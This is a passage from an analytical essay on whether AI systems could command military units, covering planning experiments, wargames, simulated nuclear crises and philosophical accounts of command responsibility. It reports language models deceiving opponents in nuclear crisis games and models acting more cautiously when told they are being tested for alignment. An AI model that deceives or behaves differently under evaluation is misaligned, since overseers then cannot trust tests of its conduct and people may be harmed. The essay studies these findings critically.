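Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as something a commander can run out of. They think a commander shouldn't use an opaque system by default. But a commander who can cope with the present threat, and expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front, might let a machine sort the surveillance reports or shoot down incoming missiles to save judgement for decisions that need it more. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of the commander's remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system and doesn't end the day close to 0 has delegated too much.

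The advice to use opaque systems sparingly is sensible, but the meter seems wrong. A commander who ends the day at 0 has nothing left for a surprise that night. The lieutenant colonel kept a company in reserve at the bridge to deal with surprises, and it would be odd to call it wasted if the enemy had never come to the ford. Using the meter also requires tired people to measure their own tiredness. Wood and Rebera recognise that some officers can't do this and would have their superiors take the decision away from them.

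The paper's case for human judgement depends partly on the claim that it is "uncodifiable", since engineers would probably have programmed it already if they could. But Wood and Rebera also describe machine learning as a process in which systems pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. AlphaGo's ability to evaluate a position was uncodifiable in this sense too. One of the paper's examples is when to spare an enemy soldier who is bathing. The difficulty of writing a rule for this is therefore weak evidence that a machine couldn't learn to recognise such cases, though it may be good evidence that a machine designed only to find targets won't.

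The argument does not need the claim that only humans can have good judgement. Even if machines could acquire it, a commander given an opaque system today would still have to decide how far to trust it. The more serious problem is whether officers can develop a reliable intuition about such systems. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, they would need long practice with a system that behaves consistently, and prompt feedback on its mistakes. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. Officers may then have too little time to learn how any one version behaves. To give its officers this kind of intuition, an army would have to keep each version in service for longer, even when a better one was available, and tell them quickly whenever it had been wrong.

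## How machines perform at planning and in unfamiliar situations

An officer deciding how far to trust a machine needs to know how well it plans, especially in situations it wasn't prepared for. Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning cannot do abduction. If they are right, machines should do worst in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have tested machines in staff exercises, wargames and simulated nuclear crises, and the results only partly support that prediction.

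### Two exercises in July 2025

The most direct support comes from *AI Command and Staff* by Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), two instructors at the U.S. Army War College. They describe two exercises with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 1 July 2025, students training as Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, but it left out Taiwan, which neither the scenario, the students' papers nor the AI had mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the task needed abductive reasoning and that generative AI, by design, cannot do it.

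On 18 July, a team on a course for senior Army staffs asked the machine for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of this delay.

The first exercise is weak evidence about abduction. People have written about Taiwan and American policy towards China for decades, so a model that had learned from their writing didn't need to invent anything to mention Taiwan. The machine didn't raise a relevant issue, which is a fault in a staff officer, but the students had the same fault and nobody thinks they are incapable of abduction. The lead facilitator, who spotted the gap, had noticed that students stopped discussing Taiwan once it dropped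 out of the news. That observation is a generalisation from past classes, so it is induction rather than abduction.

The second exercise is better evidence, though mostly of automation bias. The machine made a bad plan, and people who could have caught the mistake took half an hour to do so.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They describe one run of each exercise, and later models have long since surpassed GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. In the U.S. Army War College's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), a podcast from September, they still hold that AI can't master the art of command. But an unsigned reply to a listener on the podcast's page mentions a more recent trial, in which a foreign officer had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The two plans were "broadly similar", although they had different emphases and differed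 greatly in detail. The reply doesn't identify the model or say which plan was better.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The U.S. Air Force has compared people and machines more systematically in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and a team of military programmers built planning tools for the second and third experiments, both held in 2025.

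| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Solve problems that combine air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare |
| **People** | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable |
| **Machines** | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

Some of the machines' plans in the second experiment would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Yet the U.S. Air Force's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle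 management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the people's plans were often flawed too. The release adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, so at least some of the errors were easy to fix once found.

Checking the plans takes time, which reduces the advantage of speed. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the people needed to write three plans of their own. If seven of the ten would work, an officer who stopped at the first plan that passed would usually reach it within a few minutes, but only an officer who knows how clouds affect infrared sensors would recognise the plans that would fail. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems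 in an hour. At a minute each, either company's solutions would take more than 100 hours to check.

The third experiment seems to contradict the belief that people cope better with the unfamiliar. Its organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a Navy ship that was drifting without power, and the best tool still did about twice as well as the people. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official results, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why they flatter the machine:

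- Most of the people knew only air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The organisers put them under stress and gave them an hour.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of background, much of which the people forgot.
- The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

Headquarters in a real war are also rushed and short of specialists, so the stress was realistic. But the experiment compared people who were new to the problems with a program whose makers had prepared the material for it. Experienced planners from several services would have been a harder test. The 97% figure is also for the best tool only. Generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan.

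The problems were also unfamiliar only in a limited way. The briefing gave a planner much of the necessary information, including the commander's intent and the chance that a given jammer would work, and the difficulty was combining this information under pressure. The lieutenant colonel at the bridge, by contrast, had to recognise that an event outside the briefing had changed the problem.

In a May 2026 experiment, the Air Force linked three kinds of software tool to identify possible targets, match weapons to them and plan the supporting operations. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said that a tool let the team finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. Part of that gain may have come from the team's extra week of practice. The experiment's director told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI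 tools* (2026), that analysis of the data was still under way.

Henley's U.S. Air Force release, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), reports that a further DASH followed in July, but gives no performance figures. The director said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must decide "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems are much closer to a commander's decisions, but they will be harder to score because evaluators can't simply count the viable plans.

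### Hidden pieces and bluff

A commander also has to deal with an enemy who hides and deceives. AlphaGo never had to, because both players in Go see the whole board. In the board game Stratego, players secretly arrange their armies and try to capture each other's flag without knowing which enemy piece is which. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a game of memory, deduction and bluffing, with an estimated 10^535 possible states.

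*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat et al., 2022) presents DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego as well as human experts. DeepNash learned by playing against itself and reached third place on an online platform. A program trained this way can learn to bluff without being programmed to do so. If a bluff wins games, the program bluffs more often, and because its opponent is a copy of itself, it also learns when to treat a move as a possible bluff.

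A newer program has surpassed the best human players at a different game of hidden information, the online strategy game Generals.io, in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, as they report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so those players still won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

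These results are strong evidence that bluffing and acting on incomplete information don't require a human. But as with Go, the rules are fixed and programs can play many practice games quickly. The simulator for Generals.io, for example, can run at over 40 million frames a second.

Armies have been slower to get useful advice from such programs. Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, note that one program outranked 99.8% of players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Their search found 20 peer-reviewed systems that used similar learning methods to support military decisions. The search covered only eight countries and left out systems meant to act without a human, so it is far from a complete count of military uses.

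### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models can be given a crisis to manage without first playing millions of games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time, from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew about the replacement.

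The models deceived each other often and sometimes skilfully. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

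GPT-5.2's opponents had good information but used it badly. In one game, Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but Gemini still predicted only a threat. Payne points out that people also recognise dangers and fail to act on them.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small. The most accommodating option they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

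The games show that models can plan a deception over many turns and reason about what an opponent believes, but not that they have good judgement. A commander who never gives up anything would be dangerous. It is hard to tell how much worse the models are than people, because no people played. Human players might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game where nobody dies.

Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models handled a crisis between the United States and China much more aggressively than national security experts did. How the researchers framed the scenario also had a large effect on the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and none of them calmed the crisis down. The models in both studies are now several generations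 old.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as students who had played four crisis simulations on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so the second-round agreement was about what random guessing would produce (17% to 33%). The students weren't experts and nobody scored the decisions, so disagreeing with them doesn't make the models wrong.

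The models in that study explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about how to beat an opponent. Payne's models schemed constantly, although both studies included GPT-5.2. The difference may come from the set-up. Payne's games were duels with a winner, while the students' simulations were classroom exercises about policy. If so, a model that behaves cautiously in one exercise may not do so in another.

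Telling a model that it is being tested can change its decisions. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, adding one sentence to tell the models they were being tested for alignment with human values.

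Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, rather than because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

The result is a serious problem for an army that wants to check a machine's values in exercises before giving it command of a battalion, even though Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were trying to deceive anyone. If the machine weighs civilian deaths against success differently when it has signs that it is being tested, the exercises won't show how it would treat the village near the bridge. The army would have to make its tests hard to distinguish from operations, which is easier to do with data and messages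 than with soldiers.

### Problems nobody had solved

Wilcox and Metcalf also write that AI "does not create or produce knowledge" but only puts existing concepts into new patterns. Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because a model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that its system of that name had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

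AlphaEvolve works partly by trial and error. Language models suggest changes to a program, software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The search produced a method that the models couldn't simply have copied.

Like human discoveries, the new method can be described as a recombination of known ideas. Recombination in this sense doesn't separate machines from people, and it is clearly enough to produce something new. The claim that machines can't get beyond what they learned in training is therefore false as a general rule.

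AlphaEvolve could check its results and a commander usually can't, so its success doesn't show that machines would do equally well in command. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and checking will identify the answer that works. A commander who can try only one plan, with the same odds, has a 1% chance of success.

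The lieutenant colonel learns whether sending the reserve to the ford was right only after it has gone, and never learns what would have happened otherwise. Unlike a theorem, the problem can also change in response to attempts to solve it, because the enemy engineers may see the reserve coming and move to another crossing.

A program can check some parts of a plan much as it can check mathematics, such as whether there is enough fuel, whether a gun can reach its target and whether a sensor works through cloud. Ignoring resource limits in the War College plan and choosing the infrared weapon in the Air Force experiment were both mistakes of this kind, so machines will probably stop making them fairly soon. It is much harder to check in advance whether the attack on the bridge is a feint.

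### Tests and the people who design them

An army could check a machine's plans in a simulation. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) did this in *COA-GPT* with an early system built on GPT-4 Turbo. The system drafted plans within seconds and revised them when a person commented, and a modified version of StarCraft II then simulated them. Goecks and Waytowich report that the system produced sound plans faster than a human expert or earlier learning programs.

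The mission was to cross a river and destroy the enemy on the other side. The game's software controlled the enemy units, which took up fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, with 10 points deducted for each unit that retreated over a bridge or was lost. A commander who brought three units back over a bridge to deal with a threat in the rear would lose 30 points, however good the reason. A program trained to maximise that score would learn to avoid such retreats.

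People respond to badly chosen scores in the same way. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that the Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead, and that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Gallitelli also repeats a joke in which officials fed all their numbers into a computer in 1967 to find out when they would win the war, and the result was 1965. In a later study, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

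COA-GPT's instructions listed four bridges across the river and no ford. Even repeated perfect scores on that map would not show whether a machine would watch for an unlisted crossing upstream.

Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, made this objection in a general form. A system's designers have to list the features of a situation that matter, and a simulation built on the same list can't show that the list is complete. This is no problem for a thermostat, because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters. In more complicated cases, someone can always ask "But what if ...", and the answer may depend on something the designers left out. In 1960, an American missile-warning system was working as specified when it raised an alert over radar echoes from the rising moon, which the specification had not allowed for.

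Thompson thought that dealing with unfamiliar situations takes general intelligence, which includes the ability to bring in a consideration that normally doesn't matter. The special-purpose systems of 1985 lacked this ability. Today's general models can often do this, so the objection to them has to be that nobody knows how reliably they do it. Thompson anticipated this objection, arguing that the ability to handle the unexpected is "almost by definition" impossible to test reliably.

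That claim is too strong, because a surprise only has to be unexpected for the machine, not for the person who wrote the test. An examiner could leave the ford off the map, send engineers to it and see what the machine does. Such tests are still limited, because examiners can only include surprises they have thought of.

The same limit applies to generals. Thompson observes that nobody tests whether doctors, judges or pilots can recognise an unexpected consideration. We assume they can because they are human, and Thompson concludes that a machine should pass as human in ordinary life before anyone relies on its decisions. The assumption is fairly reasonable for people, since we have long experience of how people who manage ordinary life behave in emergencies. It would be riskier for a machine, which might talk like a person but fail where a person wouldn't.

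But an army's evidence about its generals is not very good either. In peacetime, it promotes them partly on their performance in exercises, which also have designers, rules and umpires. Generals know that they are in an exercise, just as Chupilkin's models were told about the test. Many armies go to war under commanders who have never directed a battle. Armies can at least draw on centuries of records of how human commanders behaved in real wars, but they have no comparable record for machines.

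Machines have the advantage that an army can test them far more often than it can test generals. A general who took part in two large exercises a year would need 500 years to complete 1,000. Copies of a program could complete that many in a few weeks, some against human opponents and the rest against other programs. The army would still need many scenario writers who didn't help build the program and didn't all overlook the same things.

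## Whether a machine, or a human on its behalf, can accept responsibility

U.S. Army doctrine requires commanders to accept responsibility for their units. Even many exercises might show only that a program directs a battalion well, not that it has accepted responsibility for it. What it takes to meet this requirement depends on what "responsibility" means.

### Eisenhower's note

On 5 June 1944, after giving the final order for the Allied landings in Normandy, General Dwight Eisenhower wrote a short note in case they failed. Eisenhower's *"In Case of Failure" Message* (1944) says that he has withdrawn the troops, that he based his decision to attack on the best information available, and that the troops did all that bravery could do. It ends, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." The landings succeeded, and five weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times'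 *Eisenhower had a second, secret D-day message* (2014), Eisenhower found the note in his wallet and reluctantly let an aide keep it.

In a chapter on civilian deaths caused by teams of people and AI, Devitt lists five kinds of responsibility: causal, moral, legal, role-based, and the kind people mean when they call someone a responsible person. A slightly different division fits command better, because moral responsibility combines answering for an outcome with deserving blame for it.

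| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Eisenhower, had the landings failed |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Helping to bring the outcome about | Yes, along with the weather and the German defence |
| Having a duty | It was the person's job to see to the matter | Yes, as supreme commander |
| Answering | Others may demand the person's reasons | Yes |
| Deserving blame | The person was at fault | Probably not, if the decision was reasonable |
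| Bearing punishment | An authority may impose a penalty | He might have lost his command, but failure isn't a crime |

Eisenhower's superiors could have dismissed him whether or not he had written the note, so it didn't make him liable. But in writing it he accepted responsibility, which only he could do. He changed the opening of one sentence from "This particular operation" to "My decision to attack", describing the attack as his own act instead of an event. He also absolved the troops in advance and gave up the chance to blame the weather forecasters.

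Eisenhower was offering to answer for a failure that might not have been his fault. He didn't admit a mistake. The sentence about blame begins with "if", and he defended his decision by saying he had used the best information available. The note also couldn't have settled who was at fault. If a staff officer had lost a vital report, that officer would have been to blame whatever Eisenhower wrote. Because he never had to send the note, it is evidence of what he was prepared to do that night, not of how he would have behaved at an inquiry.

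### Punishing a program

The best-known argument that machines can't be responsible is by Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaur teams. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a person done this, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow's case against trying the machine runs as follows:

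1. Anyone morally responsible for a crime must be a fit target for punishment.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless its target can suffer from it.
3. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer in the relevant way.
4. Therefore no such machine can be morally responsible.

An army could lock up or destroy the machine, or withhold any wages it earned. Sparrow thinks this might satisfy a wish for revenge without punishing anything. As a test, he asks whether, if we discovered that the machine was innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that passed would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for sending a machine.

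The second premise is open to doubt. Imprisoning a violent offender protects other people whether or not the offender suffers, and scrapping or retraining a machine would protect them too, although the army couldn't get retribution from it. The first premise also seems too strong. A dying general whom no penalty can reach can still accept responsibility for a defeat. But that general can care about the soldiers who died, and this ability to care may be what people really find lacking in a machine. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine cares about anything, so the third premise is a judgement, though a widely shared one.

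Writers often cite Andreas Matthias alongside Sparrow, but his argument is about people and doesn't depend on whether a machine can suffer. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argues that the makers and users of learning machines lose control of them, so that blaming these people becomes unjust. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he even proposes five criteria for giving machines a purely legal responsibility, which would avoid the question of whether they have minds.

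### Companies and reasons

Courts fine companies, and the public blames them, although a company has no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List tentatively argues that AI systems could qualify as responsible agents in much the same way. List and Philip Pettit had earlier set three conditions for holding a group responsible, and they did not include feelings among them. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options in moral terms, and control which one it takes.

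Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that fining a company works only because it costs the company's people something, and a program has no people inside it. This is a good reply about punishment, but it doesn't address List and Pettit's conditions. A related objection that does bear on them is that a company's moral judgement plausibly comes from its members, such as a director who is horrified by a proposal and talks the board out of it. Companies may show that something without feelings of its own can be responsible, but they don't show that it could be if nobody in it had feelings.

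On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, including moral ones. The account does not require suffering or punishment. An army could test a program for part of this by placing a family in a farmhouse near the target in a test scenario, checking whether the program changes its order, then removing the family and checking whether the order changes back. Consistent results over many pairs would be evidence that the program responds to a moral reason, or at least behaves as if it does. The results would also have to hold outside tests, since language models in Chupilkin's experiment became much less likely to start a war when told that someone was testing them.

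But Fischer and Ravizza also make responsibility depend partly on acceptance. For the process behind their actions to be their own, people must see themselves, with good grounds, as the source of what they do and as fair targets for others' resentment or gratitude. A program could respond to every relevant reason and still lack this view of itself.

### A machine's "I take responsibility"

A language model that had ordered a disastrous attack could easily produce the sentence "I take responsibility". It could add an accurate account of what it had weighed, and the army could let it pay compensation from a fund. The sentence would still mean much less than it does when an officer says it.

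A program that accepted responsibility for a harmful order would have nothing to lose, as far as anyone can tell. An officer who did so might lose a career and a reputation, and might lose sleep over what happened. The program also couldn't bind itself. If it promised the victims' families that it would never give such an order again, engineers could retrain it the following week, and the new version would keep the promise only if they made sure of it. If a hundred copies were running, it would be unclear whether one or all of them had made the promise.

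Engineers might solve the second problem by tying later versions of a machine to commitments made by earlier ones, but the first would remain unless machines came to care what happened to them. A machine's statement accepting responsibility could also do harm. Eisenhower's note drew blame away from the people under him, but a program's statement would draw it away from the people who had put the program in charge, and would be more useful to them the more convincing it sounded.

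### A landslide at the ford

If the machine can't accept responsibility, perhaps a human can do so for it. Suppose a program commands the battalion at the bridge when enemy engineers appear at the ford. It orders the guns to fire at a rain-soaked hillside instead of sending the reserve. This causes a landslide that blocks the enemy's track and buries a farmhouse where eleven people are sheltering. The program had reports that they were there but didn't warn them.

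No competent officer would have foreseen the order. The brigade commander who appointed the program had studied its record in 1,000 exercises, where it had never done anything similar. The commander had also forbidden it to shell within 500 metres of a house, and the nearest shell landed 800 metres away.

This looks like a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. In Matthias's account, responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the instructions for an ordinary product divide responsibility between its user and its manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning has no fixed behaviour for the instructions to describe. His example is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands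 an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its maker couldn't have predicted what it would learn there, and errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error.

An army could stop a program from learning once it was in command, but this wouldn't have made the landslide predictable. Sparrow argues that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer who deployed it responsible. He compares such machines to child soldiers. The adults who send these children into war don't fully control them, because the children make their own decisions, but the children are too young to bear the responsibility themselves. An army would therefore have to either blame the brigade commander unfairly or blame nobody, which would be unjust to the dead.

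Matthias dismisses statistics because a good average doesn't show who is responsible for a particular error, but commanders routinely act on averages, as when they accept that some shells will land off target. Suppose the program gives 20 orders a day, and testing showed that one in every 1,000 would wrongly kill civilians. In 50 days it gives 1,000 orders, and the chance of at least one such order is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The commander could therefore have foreseen that such an order was likely, even without foreseeing the landslide.

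That makes the commander responsible for taking the risk, though taking it wasn't necessarily wrong. If a human lieutenant colonel would have given two such orders in every 1,000, appointing the program was probably the better choice. The commander would then owe people an explanation but not deserve blame, so the only gap in responsibility would be that nobody is to blame.

### Whether the gap matters

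The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are larger than those in armies of human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. A reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), accepts that the human gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable, and doubts that anyone can neatly compare the two.

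The landslide is a hard case for Heller because the program had the farmhouse in its data, so it wasn't that sort of mistake. An officer who knew about the eleven people and gave the same order without a warning would have made a decision that a court could examine and perhaps punish. If a program in command gives that order on the same information, the result is an accident as far as every human is concerned. So machines could widen the gap even if they killed fewer people.

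Others deny that there is a special problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Wood (2026) argues that people can keep control of a weapon they can no longer reach by limiting beforehand where, when and against what it operates. Wood compares this to a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. If it cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, and a visitor with a medical condition falls ill, the owner still had control of the thermostat but forgot about the visitor.

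Wood distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems to which users offload it. A torpedo confined to one stretch of sea for one hour extends an officer's will. The program at the ford is harder to classify because it served the commander's purpose and kept to the commander's limit, but the commander had let it choose the means, and those means killed the people in the farmhouse. The thermostat's owner knew about the visitor and could have thought of the problem, whereas, by stipulation, no competent officer would have thought of the landslide.

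In practice, the wrong person taking the blame may be a greater danger than nobody taking it. Devitt thinks people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. She expects societies to punish the operators of military AI even when they don't meet these conditions, while the people who built and bought the systems go free. She calls such operators "cooked apples", as opposed to the few bad apples whom armies like to blame.

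### Signing beforehand

Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's reasons for not holding the machine responsible, and they agree that blaming an officer afterwards would be unfair. But they think an officer could fairly accept responsibility beforehand. They propose that a general or president who wants to deploy autonomous machines must first publicly accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever they do, including punishment for any crimes the machines commit. If nobody accepts, the machines should not be deployed. Taking on this responsibility would be a condition of holding the office, in return for its prestige, and the person would also get credit for the machines' successes. They compare this to a ship's captain, who takes responsibility for the crew's conduct on accepting the post.

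The brigade commander has signed to accept responsibility for the program, and eleven people are dead. The signature has real advantages, since the families know whom to ask and the commander had a strong reason to test the program thoroughly. But it is hard to see what the commander would be punished for. Blame implies fault, and agreeing to take the blame doesn't create any. If a mother volunteers to go to prison for her son's robbery, it is still unjust to imprison her. Whether blame is fair depends on whether the commander was negligent, not on the signature.

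The blank cheque is a good arrangement for everything short of criminal guilt, because consent does seem able to justify lesser burdens. An officer who accepts a post knowing that a disaster will end the appointment can't complain when it does, even if the disaster was bad luck. The U.S. Navy already treats its captains roughly this way. By signing, the commander could also commit to meeting the families, giving evidence and resigning.

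It could also make officers too cautious. A commander whose career was at stake might refuse to use a program that would have saved lives, and Filler thinks that refusal can be blameworthy too. Champagne and Tonkens would have the most senior person sign, but a president, though easy to identify, is much less able than a brigade commander to explain why this program was at this bridge.

### Too many people to ask

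Maximilian Kiener used to argue that people involved with an AI system could make themselves answerable for the harm it caused simply by declaring that they were, much as people bind themselves by promising. One objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener now argues that the declaration doesn't have to create responsibility, because the responsibility already exists.

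The argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who is not at fault runs over a child. A driver who shrugged and called it bad luck would be treating the child's family with contempt. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the family an answer despite being blameless. In general, even people who did nothing wrong are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

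Many people meet this test in the case of the landslide. The brigade commander appointed the program, engineers trained it, examiners wrote exercises without landslides in them, and somebody chose 500 metres as the safe distance. All of them contributed, and all had a duty to protect civilians. Adding more people does not reduce what each of them owes. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias and Sparrow see a gap. But questioning everyone involved is impractical, and picking one of them would be arbitrary. A person who takes responsibility solves this problem by giving others permission to direct their questions to him or her.

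This is the most convincing account of what a human could accept on a machine's behalf. It also fits Eisenhower, who was one of many people involved in the invasion and volunteered to answer for it. Kiener goes further and suggests that once people reliably answer for harm, there may be no need to blame anyone unless their answers reveal a fault, though some of the families at the ford would probably disagree.

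A more serious difficulty is that the brigade commander could give them only part of an answer. For Kiener, answering for one's conduct means giving the reasons one thought justified it. The commander can justify appointing the program and choosing the limit, but never considered whether stopping the engineers was worth eleven lives, because the question never came up. The program's records may show how it weighed those lives, but the program can't answer for the result. Eisenhower could have explained both why he was in charge and why he attacked.

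The army itself might also accept responsibility. Devitt treats military organisations as morally responsible, while noting that some philosophers deny this because an organisation can't feel guilt. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies dismiss many civilian deaths as accidents when their own rules and procedures produced them. If every battalion used the 500-metre rule and nobody had thought about landslides, the army was more at fault than any officer. The army can also change the rule everywhere and compensate the families, which a brigade commander can't. Like a company, it contains people who can be ashamed of what it did, though each may feel less ashamed if the army's apology excuses them all.

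### Commanders who refuse responsibility

In February 1862, during the American Civil War, Union troops surrounded the Confederate general John Floyd at Fort Donelson in Tennessee. Floyd feared a trial for treason if the enemy caught him, so he passed the command to his deputy, Gideon Pillow, who immediately passed it to the next general, Simon Buckner. Floyd and Pillow escaped, and Buckner surrendered. The Confederate president later removed Floyd from command.

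Floyd refused to answer for the surrender, but he had certainly been commanding the fort until he gave up the command. If exercising command required accepting responsibility, he would have stopped commanding as soon as he became unwilling to answer, and his orders from then on would have been only advice. So the premise is false as a claim about what exercising command requires. The episode does support the claim that the office of commander carries responsibility. Everyone there assumed that the two went together, so Floyd had to give up the command to avoid the responsibility, and he lost his post for trying to separate them.

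A defender of the human-only claim could adopt the weaker premise that a commander must be *able* to accept responsibility. Floyd was able to and chose not to, whereas a machine has no choice. But suppose a fourteen-year-old led one of the units of child soldiers that Sparrow describes, and the others obeyed. Nobody could justly hold the child fully responsible, yet the child would be deciding where the unit went and whom it attacked. Anyone who denies that this is command is relying on a definition. It is more natural to say that the child commands and that the adults who allowed it have done something terribly wrong.

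Responsibility is therefore a condition of commanding legitimately. That still counts heavily against machine commanders, but it leaves open whether a human who accepted responsibility for a program could make its command legitimate. This probably depends on the decision. If the program sends the fuel trucks to the wrong village, the brigade commander can apologise and fix the problem, and that is enough. But the families from the farmhouse would want to hear from someone who had weighed those eleven lives and thought the order was right, and nobody would have done that if the program had made the decision.

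## Whether people would follow a machine commander

A human who accepted responsibility for a program's orders would still need soldiers to carry them out. U.S. Army doctrine includes motivation among the capacities that command requires. Motivation here means both the commander's own drive to succeed and the ability to move other people to risk their lives.

### A commander's own drive

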